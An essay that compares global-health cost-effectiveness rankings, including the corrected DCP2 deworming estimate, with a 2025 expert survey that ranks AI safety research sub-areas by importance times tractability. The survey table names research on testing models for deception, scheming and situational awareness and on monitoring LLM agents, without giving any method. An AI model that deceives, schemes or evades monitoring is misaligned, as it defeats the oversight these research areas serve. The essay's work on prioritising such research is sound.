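# Does multiplying importance by tractability mislead the ranking of AI safety research?

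## Two ways of ranking: cost per healthy year and importance times tractability

Priority setting means deciding which worthwhile projects to fund first when there isn't enough money for all of them. In global health, economists have since the early 1990s ranked treatments and prevention programmes by how much health each one buys per dollar. The best-known rankings come from *Disease Control Priorities*, a series of reference books published by the World Bank. AI safety research got its own ranking much later, when *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) multiplied experts' average rating of each topic's importance by their average rating of its tractability, meaning roughly how far extra money would advance it.

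Critics of the health rankings say that giving one figure per treatment hides how uncertain that figure is. For example, GiveWell, a charity evaluator, found that the series' second edition had overstated the cost-effectiveness of deworming by a factor of about 100. The AI ranking also gives one figure per topic, but the two rankings produce their figures in different ways, and whether the same criticism applies to the AI ranking depends on those differences.

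### What a healthy year costs

Health programmes prevent different harms, such as death, blindness or a fortnight of fever. Economists compare these harms by converting them into disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or disability. Each condition has a disability weight between 0 (perfect health) and 1 (death), so a year lived with a condition of weight 0.2 counts as 0.2 DALYs. Analysts measure a programme's benefit by the DALYs it averts.

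Suppose a programme costs $50,000 and prevents 1,000 cases of an illness that has a weight of 0.2 and lasts six months. It averts 1,000 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 100 DALYs. Its cost-effectiveness ratio, the extra cost divided by the extra health it produces, is therefore $500 per DALY averted. A lower ratio means more health for the same money. A list of programmes ordered by their ratios is called a league table.

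The arithmetic is easy, but it depends on conventions. The calculation counts deaths as years of life lost, each with a weight of 1, but the second edition discounted future years by 3 percent annually. This reduces the 80 years ahead of a newborn to about 30, according to the edition's chapter on method, *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Priority Setting* (2006). To calculate costs, the fuller analyses multiplied the quantity of each input, such as salaries, drugs or fuel, by its price. They generally left out what patients spend on travel and waiting.

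Other conventions would change the ratios but often not the ranking, because the gaps between programmes can be enormous. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* (2006), a chapter of the companion book *Priorities in Health*, puts coronary bypass surgery at more than $25,000 per DALY averted and new antimalarial drugs, where the old ones no longer work, at $8 to $20. No refinement of the method would reverse their order. The chapter advises focusing on orders of magnitude rather than relying on point estimates.

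### Disease Control Priorities since 1993

The first edition came out in 1993, the same year as the World Bank's *Investing in Health*, which drew on it. The second came out in 2006 and included a chapter by Laxminarayan, Chow and Shahid-Salles (2006) that compiled cost-effectiveness estimates for 319 interventions. A third edition, in nine volumes, followed in the 2010s.

*The Future of Disease Control Priorities* (Jha, 2018) describes a basic method that has stayed much the same over time. Analysts identify the largest burdens of early death and disability, then apply the most cost-effective interventions to them, taking local feasibility into account. The method therefore considers the size of the burden separately from the cost-effectiveness ratio. Treatment for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, is fairly cost-effective, but few people need it. Bednets are also cost-effective, and in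 some countries they would avert a great deal of malaria. A ranking by ratio alone could put the two side by side, but a health minister would also want to know how much disease each would avert.

Jha, who helped to edit the third edition, credits the series with wide influence, though mostly through the first edition. By Jha's account, that edition informed a $1 billion portfolio of World Bank-assisted health programmes in India and the design of Mexico's health reforms, helped to persuade Bill and Melinda Gates to put money into global health, and played a part in the creation of the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria. Jha concedes that the effect is hard to quantify. Nugent (2019), in *Reflections on Norheim (2018), Disease Control Priorities Third Edition Is Published*, writes that the third edition is intended for finance officials and their counterparts in global institutions,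 yet "has not yet made a dent in national priority-setting". Nugent worked on both the second and third editions, and so had little reason to understate their influence. Private donors have also used the figures. The second edition was one of the main sources behind early charity recommendations in Giving What We Can's *Neglected tropical diseases*.

The fourth edition, the University of Bergen's *Disease Control Priorities 4*, leaves countries to set their own priorities but still uses cost per healthy year. Two of its four volumes are out. The first, the World Bank's *Country-Led Priority Setting for Health* (2025), consists mainly of case studies of how countries drew up their own lists of essential services, and it has no new global league table. Cost-effectiveness remains a core criterion in those lists, although most countries borrow their estimates from studies done elsewhere. The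 project's online tool, FairChoices, calculates dollars per healthy year gained and ranks interventions in a league table. The University of Bergen reports that Nepal, Ghana and Tanzania are using the tool to plan ten-year health reforms.

### From 149 studies to one list

Horton, Gelband and colleagues (2017) give the clearest example of such a ranking in *Ranking 93 health interventions for low- and middle-income countries by cost-effectiveness*. They searched the literature from 2000 to mid-2013 for the third edition and found 149 usable studies covering 93 interventions. They converted all costs to 2012 US dollars at market exchange rates, expressed the results per DALY averted (or a similar measure for a few interventions), and ranked the interventions in two tables, one for adults and one for children.

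Where the studies gave a range, Horton and colleagues took the geometric mean of its two ends, which is the square root of their product. This suits figures that differ by multiples, but a ranking based on it doesn't show how wide each range was. An intervention that might cost anywhere from $10 to $1,000 per DALY gets a point estimate of $100, and so does one that costs between $50 and $200.

Horton and colleagues then set two cost thresholds. They judged interventions under $200 per DALY worth considering even in low-income countries, and more than half of the 93 qualified. Those under $500 were worth considering in lower-middle-income countries. The ranking excludes equity, affordability and feasibility, which they left for each country to weigh. It also excludes any treatment that nobody has costed. They warn that the list reflects the interests of donors and manufacturers, because those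 interests determine what gets studied. Reproductive, maternal and child health made up 37 percent of the interventions, and major infectious diseases another 24 percent.

This procedure ranks treatments by dollars per unit of health and considers the size of the disease burden separately afterwards. It does not multiply an importance rating by a tractability rating. The third edition came closest to a rating exercise in choosing packages of essential services. *Resource requirements for essential universal health coverage* (Watkins, Qi and colleagues, 2020) explains that, to enter a package, an intervention had to offer good value for money, be feasible and address a considerable burden. These requirements differ from a product, in which a high score on one factor can make up for a middling score on another.

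In *Annex 3E. Methods for Appraisal of Essential UHC Interventions*, Watkins, Jamison and colleagues (2018) did use grades to pick out the most urgent 115 of the 218 interventions in those packages. They turned each cost per DALY into a grade from 4 (under about $250) down to 0 (no data and no reason to expect good value), because they judged the underlying figures too imprecise for anything finer. They graded priority to the worse off and protection from ruinous medical bills on separate scales, and settled the final list by deliberation.

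### Where the two methods are alike

The two methods are alike in that cost per healthy year is also calculated by multiplying estimates. *Guest post from David Barry about deworming cost-effectiveness* (Barry, 2013) explains how the second edition calculated its figure for deworming. The analysts modelled how many people in each region had each symptom of worm infection, estimated the share that treatment would cure, and assigned each symptom a duration and a disability weight. They then multiplied these estimates and used the cost of a treatment to get a cost per DALY.

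Some of those factors are well measured, including, Barry thinks, the cure rates. Others are less certain. As an example of uncertainty in disease modelling, Barry cites estimates of annual malaria deaths. The World Health Organization gave a range of 537,000 to 907,000, while a study in *The Lancet* gave 929,000 to 1,685,000, which doesn't overlap with the first range. For lifelong cognitive impairment from worms, the usual disability weight was 0.024, and Barry could find little reasoning behind it beyond the idea that a small disability should get a small number. Preventing that impairment accounted for more than half of the benefit.

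Errors in a product multiply. In the invented programme above, suppose the disability weight could be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4 and the illness could last from three months to a year. Each estimate is off by at most a factor of two in either direction, but the cost per DALY could be anywhere from $125 to $2,000, a sixteenfold range around the original $500.

The AI ranking works similarly but uses fewer inputs. It gives each item a promise score, which is its average importance rating times its average tractability rating. The ratings each run from 1 to 5, so the score cannot exceed 25. Both methods combine uncertain inputs into one number per item, by multiplication or by division, which behaves the same way.

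A cost-effectiveness ratio is measured in dollars per year of healthy life, and later evidence can show it to be wrong, whereas the promise score has no unit. Health economists also rank surveys of expert opinion among the weakest kinds of evidence, for use when trials and good statistical studies are missing, but the promise score consists entirely of expert opinion. However, the health analysts' best evidence often covers only one factor in the calculation, as when a randomised trial of a drug doesn't measure how many people have the disease.

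### Three kinds of spread

Arguments about rankings often use "uncertainty" and "variance" for three different things, which a fishing example can illustrate. Suppose a friend says that an angler at a certain lake catches three fish a day on average.

The friend has been to the lake only twice, so the true average may be one, or six. Estimate uncertainty is how far a reported number may lie from the true one. More visits would reduce it.

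If five anglers score the lake from 1 to 5, two might give it a 5 and three a 1. In the AI survey, expert disagreement means this kind of spread in experts' ratings of the same sub-area, or research topic. It is a poor guide to the uncertainty of an estimate, because five anglers who have all read the same magazine article may agree perfectly and be wrong.

Suppose ten years of records put the average at exactly three fish a day. A visitor may still catch nothing on nine days out of ten and thirty fish on the tenth. This spread in daily catches is outcome variance, and more records won't reduce it. In research funding, outcome variance is the spread of results that money could produce in an area, from nothing to a breakthrough. The expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 30 = 3 fish. A second lake that yields three fish every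 day has the same expected value and no outcome variance. Someone who needs dinner tonight should go to the second lake, but someone who can fish all summer and freeze the catch has no reason to prefer it.

The ranges in health tables often show known differences between places. In the second edition, treating active tuberculosis in people without HIV cost $15 per DALY on average, and between $6 and $31 depending on the region. Much of a gap like that comes from local prices. *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis for Priority Setting* states that most of the edition's ranges reflect this kind of variation and have no statistical meaning. Only a few chapters, including those on tuberculosis and malaria, gave confidence intervals.

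### The argument to be tested

With these terms in place, the case against the promise score can be set out in steps.

1. Cost-effectiveness rankings in global health have misled people who relied on them, because a single ratio hid how uncertain it was.
2. The promise score likewise gives each sub-area a single number, which comes from multiplying uncertain judgements.
3. The product of average importance and average tractability does not measure anything a funder wants more of, such as harm prevented per dollar.
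4. The score hides both estimate uncertainty and expert disagreement.
5. The score favours sub-areas on which experts agree.
6. The score favours narrow sub-areas over broad ones.
7. Funders of research should not favour an area because it is agreed upon, narrow or predictable, since much of the expected value of research may lie in rare breakthroughs.
8. Therefore ranking by the promise score misleads research funders, as ranking by cost per DALY misled health donors.

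Premise 2 is true by construction. Each of the other premises could be false independently, and a conclusion about one ranking may not apply to the other. For instance, premise 3 does not count against the health tables, because donors plainly want healthy years of life per dollar, however poorly that quantity has been estimated.

Premises 4 and 5 are also hard to reconcile. A narrow spread of ratings can't directly raise a score that doesn't take spread into account, so anyone who holds both premises has to explain how else agreement moves a sub-area up the list.

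The comparison with health depends on premise 1's claim about why donors went wrong. If they went wrong because they couldn't see the uncertainty in a ratio, then any ranking that gives one number per item has the same problem. But if the cause was spreadsheet errors, the remedy is to publish the spreadsheet, and the AI score may not have that problem.

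## How cost-effectiveness rankings have misled in global health

A ranking can mislead donors because its arithmetic is wrong, because its inputs are wrong or unsuitable, or because readers aren't given the facts they need to interpret even a correct figure. Each fault has a different remedy. The best-documented failure in global health, the second edition's estimate for deworming, had all three faults.

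### The deworming estimate

The second edition put the cost of treating soil-transmitted worms (roundworm, whipworm and hookworm) at $3.41 per DALY averted, and only hygiene promotion ranked higher. At that price, a dollar spent on deworming would avert as many DALYs as $34 spent on family planning or more than $90 spent on drug-resistant tuberculosis. Several charity evaluators, including GiveWell, cited the figure, as did an article in *The Lancet* and a consortium working to end child hunger.

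GiveWell became suspicious partly because another study had estimated $280. Its staff corresponded with six scholars over several months before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the published estimate. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming* (2011) describes the five errors they found. Correcting all five raised the cost to $326.43 per DALY, about 96 times the published figure. The estimate's authors confirmed the major errors.

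Nearly all of the benefit in the spreadsheet came from one symptom of roundworm, a cognitive impairment equivalent to losing 5 to 10 IQ points. In the spreadsheet's figures for Latin America, 45,060 of 208,530 schoolchildren, or about 22 percent, had this impairment. Each case had a disability weight of 0.463, nearly half that of death (1) and not much below that of blindness (0.6).

The number of cases came from an ambiguously labelled table in an unpublished paper. The table listed children at risk of the impairment, and only about 5 percent of those children have it. The analysts treated them all as ill, which overstated the number by a factor of 20. They also applied the table's rate for children, 4,506 per 100,000 (45,060 per million), to a million people of all ages. Only 208,530 of those people were between 5 and 14, so this overstated the number by a further factor of about 4.8.

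The disability weight should have been 0.024, about a nineteenth of 0.463. The analysts had copied 0.463 correctly from the official list of weights, but the list had swapped the entries for cognitive impairment and intestinal blockage, as one of its authors confirmed to GiveWell.

For this one symptom, the three factors multiply:

20 × 4.8 × 19.3 ≈ 1,850

In the spreadsheet, the average child lost 0.216 × 0.463 ≈ 0.1 DALYs a year to the impairment. The corrected loss is 0.00225 × 0.024 ≈ 0.00005 DALYs a year.

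The cost per DALY rose 96-fold rather than 1,850-fold because the total benefit is a sum over many symptoms, and the spreadsheet had exaggerated the others less. Once the roundworm impairment shrank to its proper size, the other symptoms made up most of what remained. A follow-up post, GiveWell's *Some considerations against more investment in cost-effectiveness estimates* (2011), gives the cost at each stage of the correction:

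| Version of the calculation | Cost per DALY |
|---|---|
| As published | $3.41 |
| Only the roundworm weights corrected | $23.92 |
| Prevalence and whipworm weights corrected, roundworm weights left wrong | $256 |
| Prevalence and both sets of weights corrected | $529 |
| Duration of a whipworm symptom corrected as well | $326 |
| Lifelong effects added | $138 |

Correcting the roundworm weights alone multiplied the cost by seven, but correcting them after the prevalence had been fixed multiplied it by two. The effect of an error in one input therefore depended on the errors in the others. One mistake even made deworming look less cost-effective, because the spreadsheet listed a whipworm symptom as lasting 0.05 years (about 18 days) instead of a full year.

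A worm specialist could have caught the problem with one multiplication. If 22 percent of Latin America's 110 million schoolchildren had a symptom with a disability weight of 0.463, the region would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year to that symptom alone. The official estimate for all roundworm symptoms in those children was 31,000 DALYs.

The corrected figure of $326 overstates the cost of deworming. GiveWell thought it too high because the second edition had counted only one year of benefit, even for a child whom treatment saved from death. Jonah Sinick, a GiveWell volunteer, made a separate estimate from the literature and got $82.54, mostly by using a lower cost per child. GiveWell's own best estimate at the time was $30 to $80 per DALY. That is 9 to 23 times the published figure, but still below the $100 that the World Bank once described as highly cost-effective for poor countries (a benchmark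 that Laxminarayan and colleagues, in the second edition, call arbitrary). GiveWell continued to regard deworming as highly promising. Donors who chose it because of the ranking may well have done a lot of good, though probably far less than 34 times as much as family planning would have.

The second edition also had a misprint. For schistosomiasis, another worm disease, one page gave a cost of $3.36 to $6.92 per DALY. The correct figures, $336 to $692, appeared elsewhere in the book.

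### Why nobody noticed for five years

The chapter on worms had 18 authors, including leading specialists, and readers had cited its estimate of $3.41 per DALY for five years before GiveWell checked it. GiveWell suggests that a cost per DALY is too abstract to compare with what a doctor knows from practice. A specialist would have had to open the spreadsheet and learn how it worked to see that the estimate was wrong.

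GiveWell concluded that donors should put little weight on estimates they cannot check, and doubted that spending more on such estimates would help much. Simple calculations ignore local conditions, even though the corrected cost ranged from $77 in East Asia and the Pacific to $412 in the Middle East and North Africa. Accounting for those conditions makes a calculation more complicated and therefore harder for outsiders to check.

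Several readers disagreed in the comments. Carl Shulman pointed out that the project's $3.5 million grant was tiny compared with the many billions spent on aid, and proposed paying independent teams to look for flaws in the estimates, starting with the top-rated ones. Will Crouch worried that people would go from distrusting one source to distrusting cost-effectiveness estimates in general. He argued that if simple checks could improve the figures this much, the world should fund more of this research.

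Nick Beckstead was 90 percent confident that a check of another highly rated estimate in the second edition would not find it off by a factor of 100 because of simple computational errors, and 70 percent confident that it would not find it off by a factor of 10. Beckstead meant this as a defence of using the figures. A 30 percent chance of a tenfold error is high for a published reference work, although a donor choosing between two programmes whose cost-effectiveness differs a thousandfold could accept that risk.

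### Whose lives a caesarean saves

Arnold, Griffin and colleagues (2019) used the third edition's figures to help design packages of health services. In *A one stop shop for cost-effectiveness evidence?*, they praise the edition's scale but say they often couldn't tell what a cost-effectiveness ratio meant.

Their main example is the emergency caesarean. For its own package, Malawi relied on a study from neighbouring Zambia, in which the operation cost $300 and averted 27.19 DALYs, or $11 per DALY. The third edition gave $1,600 to $2,600 for low- and middle-income countries as a whole. To find out why, Arnold and colleagues had to consult the study behind that range, which modelled 49 countries. The study's figure for Malawi was $274 per DALY, from a cost of $133 and a benefit of 0.48 DALYs.

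The study with the better ratio has about twice the cost of the other, but 57 times the health benefit. The Zambian study's benefit included babies who would otherwise die, while the modelling study counted only the mothers. Both are ways of counting DALYs, but the second would badly mislead a health minister who wants to save babies as well as mothers. The third edition's range is odd even as a summary of the modelling study, because the estimates for 45 of the 49 countries were below $1,000.

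Differences like these can decide whether a country pays for an operation. Horton and colleagues used a threshold of $200 for low-income countries. A caesarean at $11 is well below that threshold, one at $274 is narrowly above it, and one at $1,600 is far above it. Horton and colleagues placed emergency obstetric care, a broader category than caesareans, below $200.

Arnold and colleagues also found that the third edition usually left out the comparator, the alternative against which a study measured the extra cost and health. Suppose a new drug costs $100 per patient and averts 1 DALY, while an old drug costs $60 and averts 0.9. Compared with no treatment, the new drug costs $100 per DALY averted. Compared with the old drug, it costs $40 more and averts 0.1 more DALYs, which is $400 per DALY averted. A country that already supplies the old drug needs the second figure, but it can't tell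 which figure it has been given if the comparator is missing.

The main text of the third edition gave only point estimates. Arnold and colleagues feared that readers would treat every figure as equally certain instead of looking for ranges in the original studies. They recommended that future editions report the comparator, the uncertainty, and the costs and benefits per patient, which a ministry can use to work out a programme's totals.

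Some countries now borrow fewer cost-effectiveness figures from other countries. In *Generalised cost-effectiveness analysis of 159 health interventions*, Eregata, Hailu and colleagues (2021) compiled ratios specifically for Ethiopia's essential health package, because few existing studies came from Ethiopia or applied directly to it.

### League tables built from unlike studies

Health economists raised many of these objections before the first edition of *Disease Control Priorities* became influential. In *Some guidelines on the use of cost effectiveness league tables* (1993), Mason, Drummond and Torrance traced each figure in a British league table of 21 treatments to its source. The table ranked treatments by cost per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a measure of health gained that resembles the DALY averted. The cost per QALY ranged from £220 for cholesterol testing and diet advice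 to £126,290 for one use of a drug against anaemia in dialysis patients.

Twenty of the 21 figures came from six studies, and Mason and colleagues could not find the source of the other. Most of the studies discounted future costs and benefits by 5 percent a year. The study that supplied all three figures for brain surgery did not discount, although the surgery could prevent up to 30 years of disability. At 5 percent, 30 years of benefit shrink to about 15, so discounting could roughly double the cost per QALY. Surgery for head injury, second in the table at £240, would then fall behind a family doctor's advice to stop smoking, at £270.

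The studies also compared treatments with different alternatives: doing nothing, a minimal service, or the same service for fewer people. Only one figure included the value of patients' time, which pushed that treatment down the list. The order therefore partly reflected who had done each study and how, although a reader of the table would naturally take it to reflect value for money.

Drummond, Torrance and Mason (1993), in *Cost-effectiveness league tables*, similarly concluded that a league table is useful only if decision makers can judge whether the evidence is reliable and relevant where they work. Standard methods would help, and Mauskopf, Rutten and Schonfeld (2003), in *Cost-Effectiveness League Tables*, proposed a set of them along with fuller tables. Progress has been slow, and *Comprehensive league table of cost-utility ratios*, a 2022 compilation of 79 studies from India, still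 names differences between studies as its main challenge.

Even when studies use comparable methods, uncertainty in their estimates can change a ranking. Briggs (1999), in *Handling uncertainty in economic evaluation*, plotted seven interventions whose ranges overlapped so much that a completely different order was possible. Briggs and Gray (1999), in *Handling uncertainty in economic evaluations of healthcare interventions*, reviewed 492 studies, extracted 548 British results, and kept the 333 that used comparable methods. Only 61 of the 333 had a full range. Ranking those 61 by the high or low end of the range instead of the point estimate changed the order considerably.

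This test could exaggerate the problem, because overlapping ranges show only that an order might be wrong, not that it probably is. It could also understate the problem, because the typical British study had varied just two of its inputs to produce its range, so the true ranges were probably wider.

Averages can hide differences between patients too. In one study that Briggs and Gray cite, an implanted defibrillator cost an average of £57,000 per year of life saved. For the patients at highest risk it cost £22,000, and for some others around £700,000. Better data on the average would not help a doctor decide which patients should get the device.

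### What a ratio cannot tell a budget holder

Even exact and comparable ratios could mislead a budget holder. *Thresholds for the cost–effectiveness of interventions* (Marseille, Larson and colleagues, 2015) describes the standard way to use a league table, which is to fund the intervention with the lowest ratio, then the next lowest, and so on until the money runs out. This method assumes that interventions don't affect one another's results and that the budget holder can buy as much or as little of each as the budget allows.

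Suppose a ministry has $1 million. Programme A costs $600,000 and averts 6,000 DALYs, at $100 per DALY. Programmes B and C each cost $500,000 and avert 4,500 DALYs, at about $111 per DALY. None of them works at a smaller scale. If the ministry follows the ranking, it funds A, cannot afford B or C with the remaining $400,000, and averts 6,000 DALYs. Funding B and C instead would avert 9,000.

Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni have made this kind of objection since the early 1990s. In *Cost-effectiveness ratios* (1994), they argued that league tables are inadequate for deciding how to use resources more efficiently. They said analysts should identify what a health service would have to cut to pay for a new programme, and recommend the programme only if it produced more health than the cut destroyed. In 2006, they added that using ratios in practice raises health spending without any evidence of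 greater benefit.

Other economists replied that most of these problems come from misusing the ratios. They said analysts should first discard any option that costs more and achieves less than another, then compare each larger version of a programme with the next smaller one. They accepted that programmes available only in fixed sizes pose a real but well-known difficulty.

*Cost effectiveness analysis in health care* (Donaldson, Currie and Mitton, 2002) uses an old example to show why a program should be compared with the next smaller version of itself. In the 1970s the American Cancer Society recommended testing each stool sample up to six times for signs of colon cancer. The first round found about 66 of an expected 72 cases, at $1,175 per case. All six rounds together cost $2,451 per case. But the sixth round cost an extra $13,190 and found almost nothing that the first five had missed,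 so each additional case cost more than $47 million. A league table with only the $2,451 figure would make the sixth test look far more cost-effective than it was.

Donaldson and colleagues also searched four leading medical journals and found 46 relevant evaluations from 1999 to 2001. In 32 of them, researchers recommended a treatment or called it cost-effective even though it cost more than current care. None of the 46 mentioned that the extra money would have to come from somewhere.

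Birch and Gafni had suggested leaving league tables to the sports pages. *Cost-effectiveness league tables* (1995), a reply subtitled "think of the fans", defended published figures as long as researchers use standard methods and readers interpret the results intelligently. But it presented the figures only as a way to start a local debate about priorities, not to settle it.

### Which faults a range would have revealed

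Critics of rankings often ask for a range beside each number. That would cure some of these faults but leave others untouched.

| Fault | Type | Would a range have revealed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Counting children at risk as ill, and using the wrong population | Arithmetic | No |
| Swapped disability weights for roundworm | Input | Only if analysts had allowed for a nineteenfold error in the weight |
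| Omitting newborns from the caesarean estimate | Input | Only if analysts had run the calculation both ways |
| Mixing discount rates and comparators | Input | Only if each study had tried the others' methods |
| Misplaced decimal point | Presentation | No |
| Leaving out the comparator or the total cost | Presentation | No |
| Ranking by point estimates when ranges overlap | Presentation | Yes |

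In the deworming case, even a generous range, from a quarter of the $3.41 estimate to four times it, would have stopped at about $14, well short of GiveWell's $30 to $80. Such a range might have made matters worse by making $3.41 look carefully tested. The errors came to light because someone had access to the spreadsheet and was willing to spend months on it.

If analysts widened every range equally to allow for undetected blunders, along the lines of Beckstead's 30 percent, donors would learn little about which programme to choose. Donors would need a reason to distrust some figures more than others, such as a hidden calculation or a place at the very top of the list, where figures are more likely to be overestimates.

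The premise that donors went wrong because they saw a single ratio without its uncertainty therefore fits Briggs and Gray's overlapping ranges much better than it fits deworming. It is also hard to say how much harm the deworming figure did. Charities and researchers cited it widely, but citations don't show how much money donors moved because of it, or what that money would otherwise have bought.

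### The case for ranking anyway

Horton and colleagues offer their ranking of 93 interventions as one input among several. They see its main use as showing what a country gives up when it funds something less cost-effective, and they expect the order to change. Vaccines against pneumococcus and rotavirus were expensive per DALY in the second edition's review, but after prices fell they cost less than $100 per DALY in low-income countries. School programmes for adolescent health and nutrition looked less cost-effective than before, because newer studies gave more cautious estimates of their long-term benefits.

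A rough ranking can also stay correct despite large errors when the gaps in cost-effectiveness are as wide as the one between bypass surgery and antimalarial drugs. *Progressive Realisation of Universal Health Coverage in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* compares about 480 interventions in each of two regions, and their cost-effectiveness ratios span several orders of magnitude. Tobacco taxes and limits on salt in manufactured food cost less than $1 per healthy year gained.

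Wilson, Davies and colleagues (2019), in *Can cost-effectiveness results be combined into a coherent league table?*, examined how well interventions can be ranked when the studies evaluating them differ. They collected 21 studies from New Zealand, with discount rates from 0 to 10 percent and time horizons from one year to a lifetime. Four interventions saved money, 15 were cost-effective and two were not. Wilson and colleagues considered the table reasonably coherent when divided into those three groups, and suggested that differences of less than a factor of two may not matter much for decisions.

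Even the groups depend partly on method. Hospital stroke units cost about NZ$8,000 per QALY when assessed over a lifetime, but NZ$50,500 over the first year. Wilson and colleagues' threshold was about NZ$45,000, so using the one-year figure would have changed stroke units from cost-effective to not cost-effective. A fuller table can at least make such choices easier to examine. *Comparing health gains, costs and cost-effectiveness of 100s of interventions* (Carvalho, Vieira Sousa and colleagues, 2022) includes health gains and costs alongside the ratios in an interactive table for Australia and New Zealand.

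Setting priorities without following a cost-effectiveness ranking can also lead to errors. *Assessing the use of an essential health package* examined the 55 interventions in Malawi's package in 2008. Thirty-three cost less than $150 per DALY, 12 cost more, and 10 had no estimate. The package left out 15 cost-effective interventions that each addressed one of the country's 20 most burdensome health problems. This evidence is partly circular, since it uses cost-effectiveness ratios to criticize a package that didn't follow them. But some of those ratios would have to be very wrong for the package to have been the best use of Malawi's money.

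Mason and colleagues listed the faults of the British table but didn't want to abolish league tables. Officials have to compare treatments somehow, and Mason and colleagues thought that doing it informally, without a table, would probably be worse.

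## The 2025 survey that ranked AI research areas by a product

Until May 2025, AI safety research had no ranking comparable to the health league tables. Reviews of the field described open problems without ranking them, and earlier expert surveys covered governance practices or general attitudes to AI safety. O'Brien and colleagues, who published their survey through the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, wanted to tell funders which technical research would reduce risk most per extra dollar. They asked researchers for their opinions because nobody has run a trial of how a research grant affects the risk of an AI disaster, whereas health economists can often start from a drug trial.

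### How the survey worked

The survey's list has 105 sub-areas in 20 categories, drawn mainly from a 2024 review of safety problems in large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots). About 15 experts helped to revise it. The list covers technical work on or around an AI model, so it leaves out laws and policies. It ranges from "debate", in which AI models criticise each other's reasoning in front of a human judge, to tamper-proof casings for computer hardware.

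They then invited 515 researchers, many of whom had written papers chosen as examples of work in each sub-area. Between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, 53 people, or about one in ten, rated at least one sub-area. Each respondent chose one or more categories that matched their expertise, saw the three to seven sub-areas in each, and could skip any they didn't know. This produced 546 assessments, about ten per respondent and five per sub-area. Of the 43 people who described their background, one worked for a government, 84 percent named machine learning or computer science as their main field, and 7 percent named public policy.

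For each sub-area, respondents gave their level of agreement with two statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

The importance statement was that solving the sub-area's core challenges and putting the solutions into practice would "significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI. Severe harm meant more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.

The tractability statement was that about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to "significant, measurable advancements" on those challenges.

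The harm threshold gave experts from different backgrounds a concrete idea of what to count, and $10 million over two years is an amount many funders could spend. Neither statement covers neglectedness (how few resources a problem already receives).

People rated only the sub-areas they knew, so different sub-areas had different judges. A 4 from specialists in hardware security may not mean the same as a 4 from specialists in interactions between AI systems. The British league table of 21 treatments had a similar problem, because its figures came from studies with different methods. Respondents might also favour their own fields. O'Brien and colleagues hoped that asking everyone about their own field would at least spread this bias evenly, but they couldn't check because the survey was anonymous. The people who chose the category on the theory of deep learning gave it some of the lowest ratings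 in the survey, which suggests that the bias wasn't overwhelming, although only three people rated it.

### Multiplying the averages

O'Brien and colleagues multiply the two averages to get the promise score, on the grounds that "areas must excel in both dimensions to warrant prioritization".

Multiplying the ratings penalises imbalance between them. Uncertainty quantification (measuring how sure a model is of its predictions) averaged 3.75 for both importance and tractability. Access control (here, restricting who can reach a model's internals) averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. Adding the ratings would give 7.5 in both cases. Multiplying them gives 14.06 for uncertainty quantification, which ranks 35th, and 13.06 for access control, which ranks 44th.

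But the penalty is mild, and a very high rating can still make up for a middling one. Research on how LLMs reason scored 17.5, with an importance of 5.00 and a tractability of only 3.50. It finished just ahead of evaluation methodology, which averaged more than 4 on both and scored 17.4. Requiring a minimum on each rating would serve the stated aim more directly. O'Brien and colleagues say they also did this, including a sub-area on their list of the 15 most promising only if it averaged at least 4 ("agree") on both.

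The published list doesn't follow that rule. It is the first 15 rows of the full table, and it includes two sub-areas that don't meet the rule, the research on LLM reasoning and a sub-area on the safety of interacting AI systems whose tractability averaged 3.86. Exactly 15 sub-areas do meet the rule, but the list omits two of them. These are transparency and communication between AI agents (16th in the full ranking) and pluralistic value alignment (19th), which means designing AI to accommodate people with different values. A funder who relied on the list would overlook both.

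The text also has smaller errors, ranking evaluation methodology 12th and the detection of hidden capabilities 7th, while the table has them 14th and 6th. None of this changes a score, and anyone can find the mistakes in a few minutes because the full table gives both averages and the number of raters for every ranked sub-area. GiveWell needed months and an unpublished spreadsheet to find the errors in the deworming estimate. But an expert's opinion can't be checked against a source, as GiveWell could do with a disability weight.

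### What the experts rated highest

These five sub-areas had the highest promise scores. The number of raters is in brackets.

| Sub-area | Importance | Tractability | Promise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for knowledge useful in chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
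| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring LLM agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for cyberattack and defence skills | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

LLM agents are systems that carry out tasks of many steps, such as writing and running software, without constant supervision.

Most of the top areas involve finding out what AI systems can do or are doing. By O'Brien and colleagues' count, nine of the top 15 concern evaluation, detection or monitoring. All six sub-areas of research on interactions among several AI systems ranked in the top 18.

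Theoretical research mostly ranked low. The three lowest-ranked sub-areas were all about the mathematics of how neural networks learn, with promise scores between 4.67 and 6.67. Formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a safety requirement, ranked 54th. Theory about evaluation was an exception, at 24th.

The ratings don't quite support blaming the two-year horizon, although $10 million is more likely to produce a new test than a new theory in that time. Double descent, the finding that a model's errors can rise and then fall again as it gets bigger, averaged 3.33 for tractability but 2.00 for importance. Its three raters leaned towards expecting money to bring progress, but doubted that the progress would prevent severe harm.

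In their comments, some respondents raised problems that the score does not measure separately. One worried that research on forecasting abilities, the top-ranked sub-area, would help developers build more dangerous systems and so cancel out its safety benefits. In comments on monitoring agents, respondents pointed to its overlap with surveillance and recommended funding systems outside direct government control.

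### Sub-areas without a score

O'Brien and colleagues excluded any sub-area with fewer than three ratings for either statement. This removed 29 of the 105:

- all 20 sub-areas in fairness, privacy, ethics and accountability
- all four on the safety of systems other than LLMs, such as robots
- four of the seven on how LLMs learn, reason and improve with scale
- tests of whether AI can do AI research.

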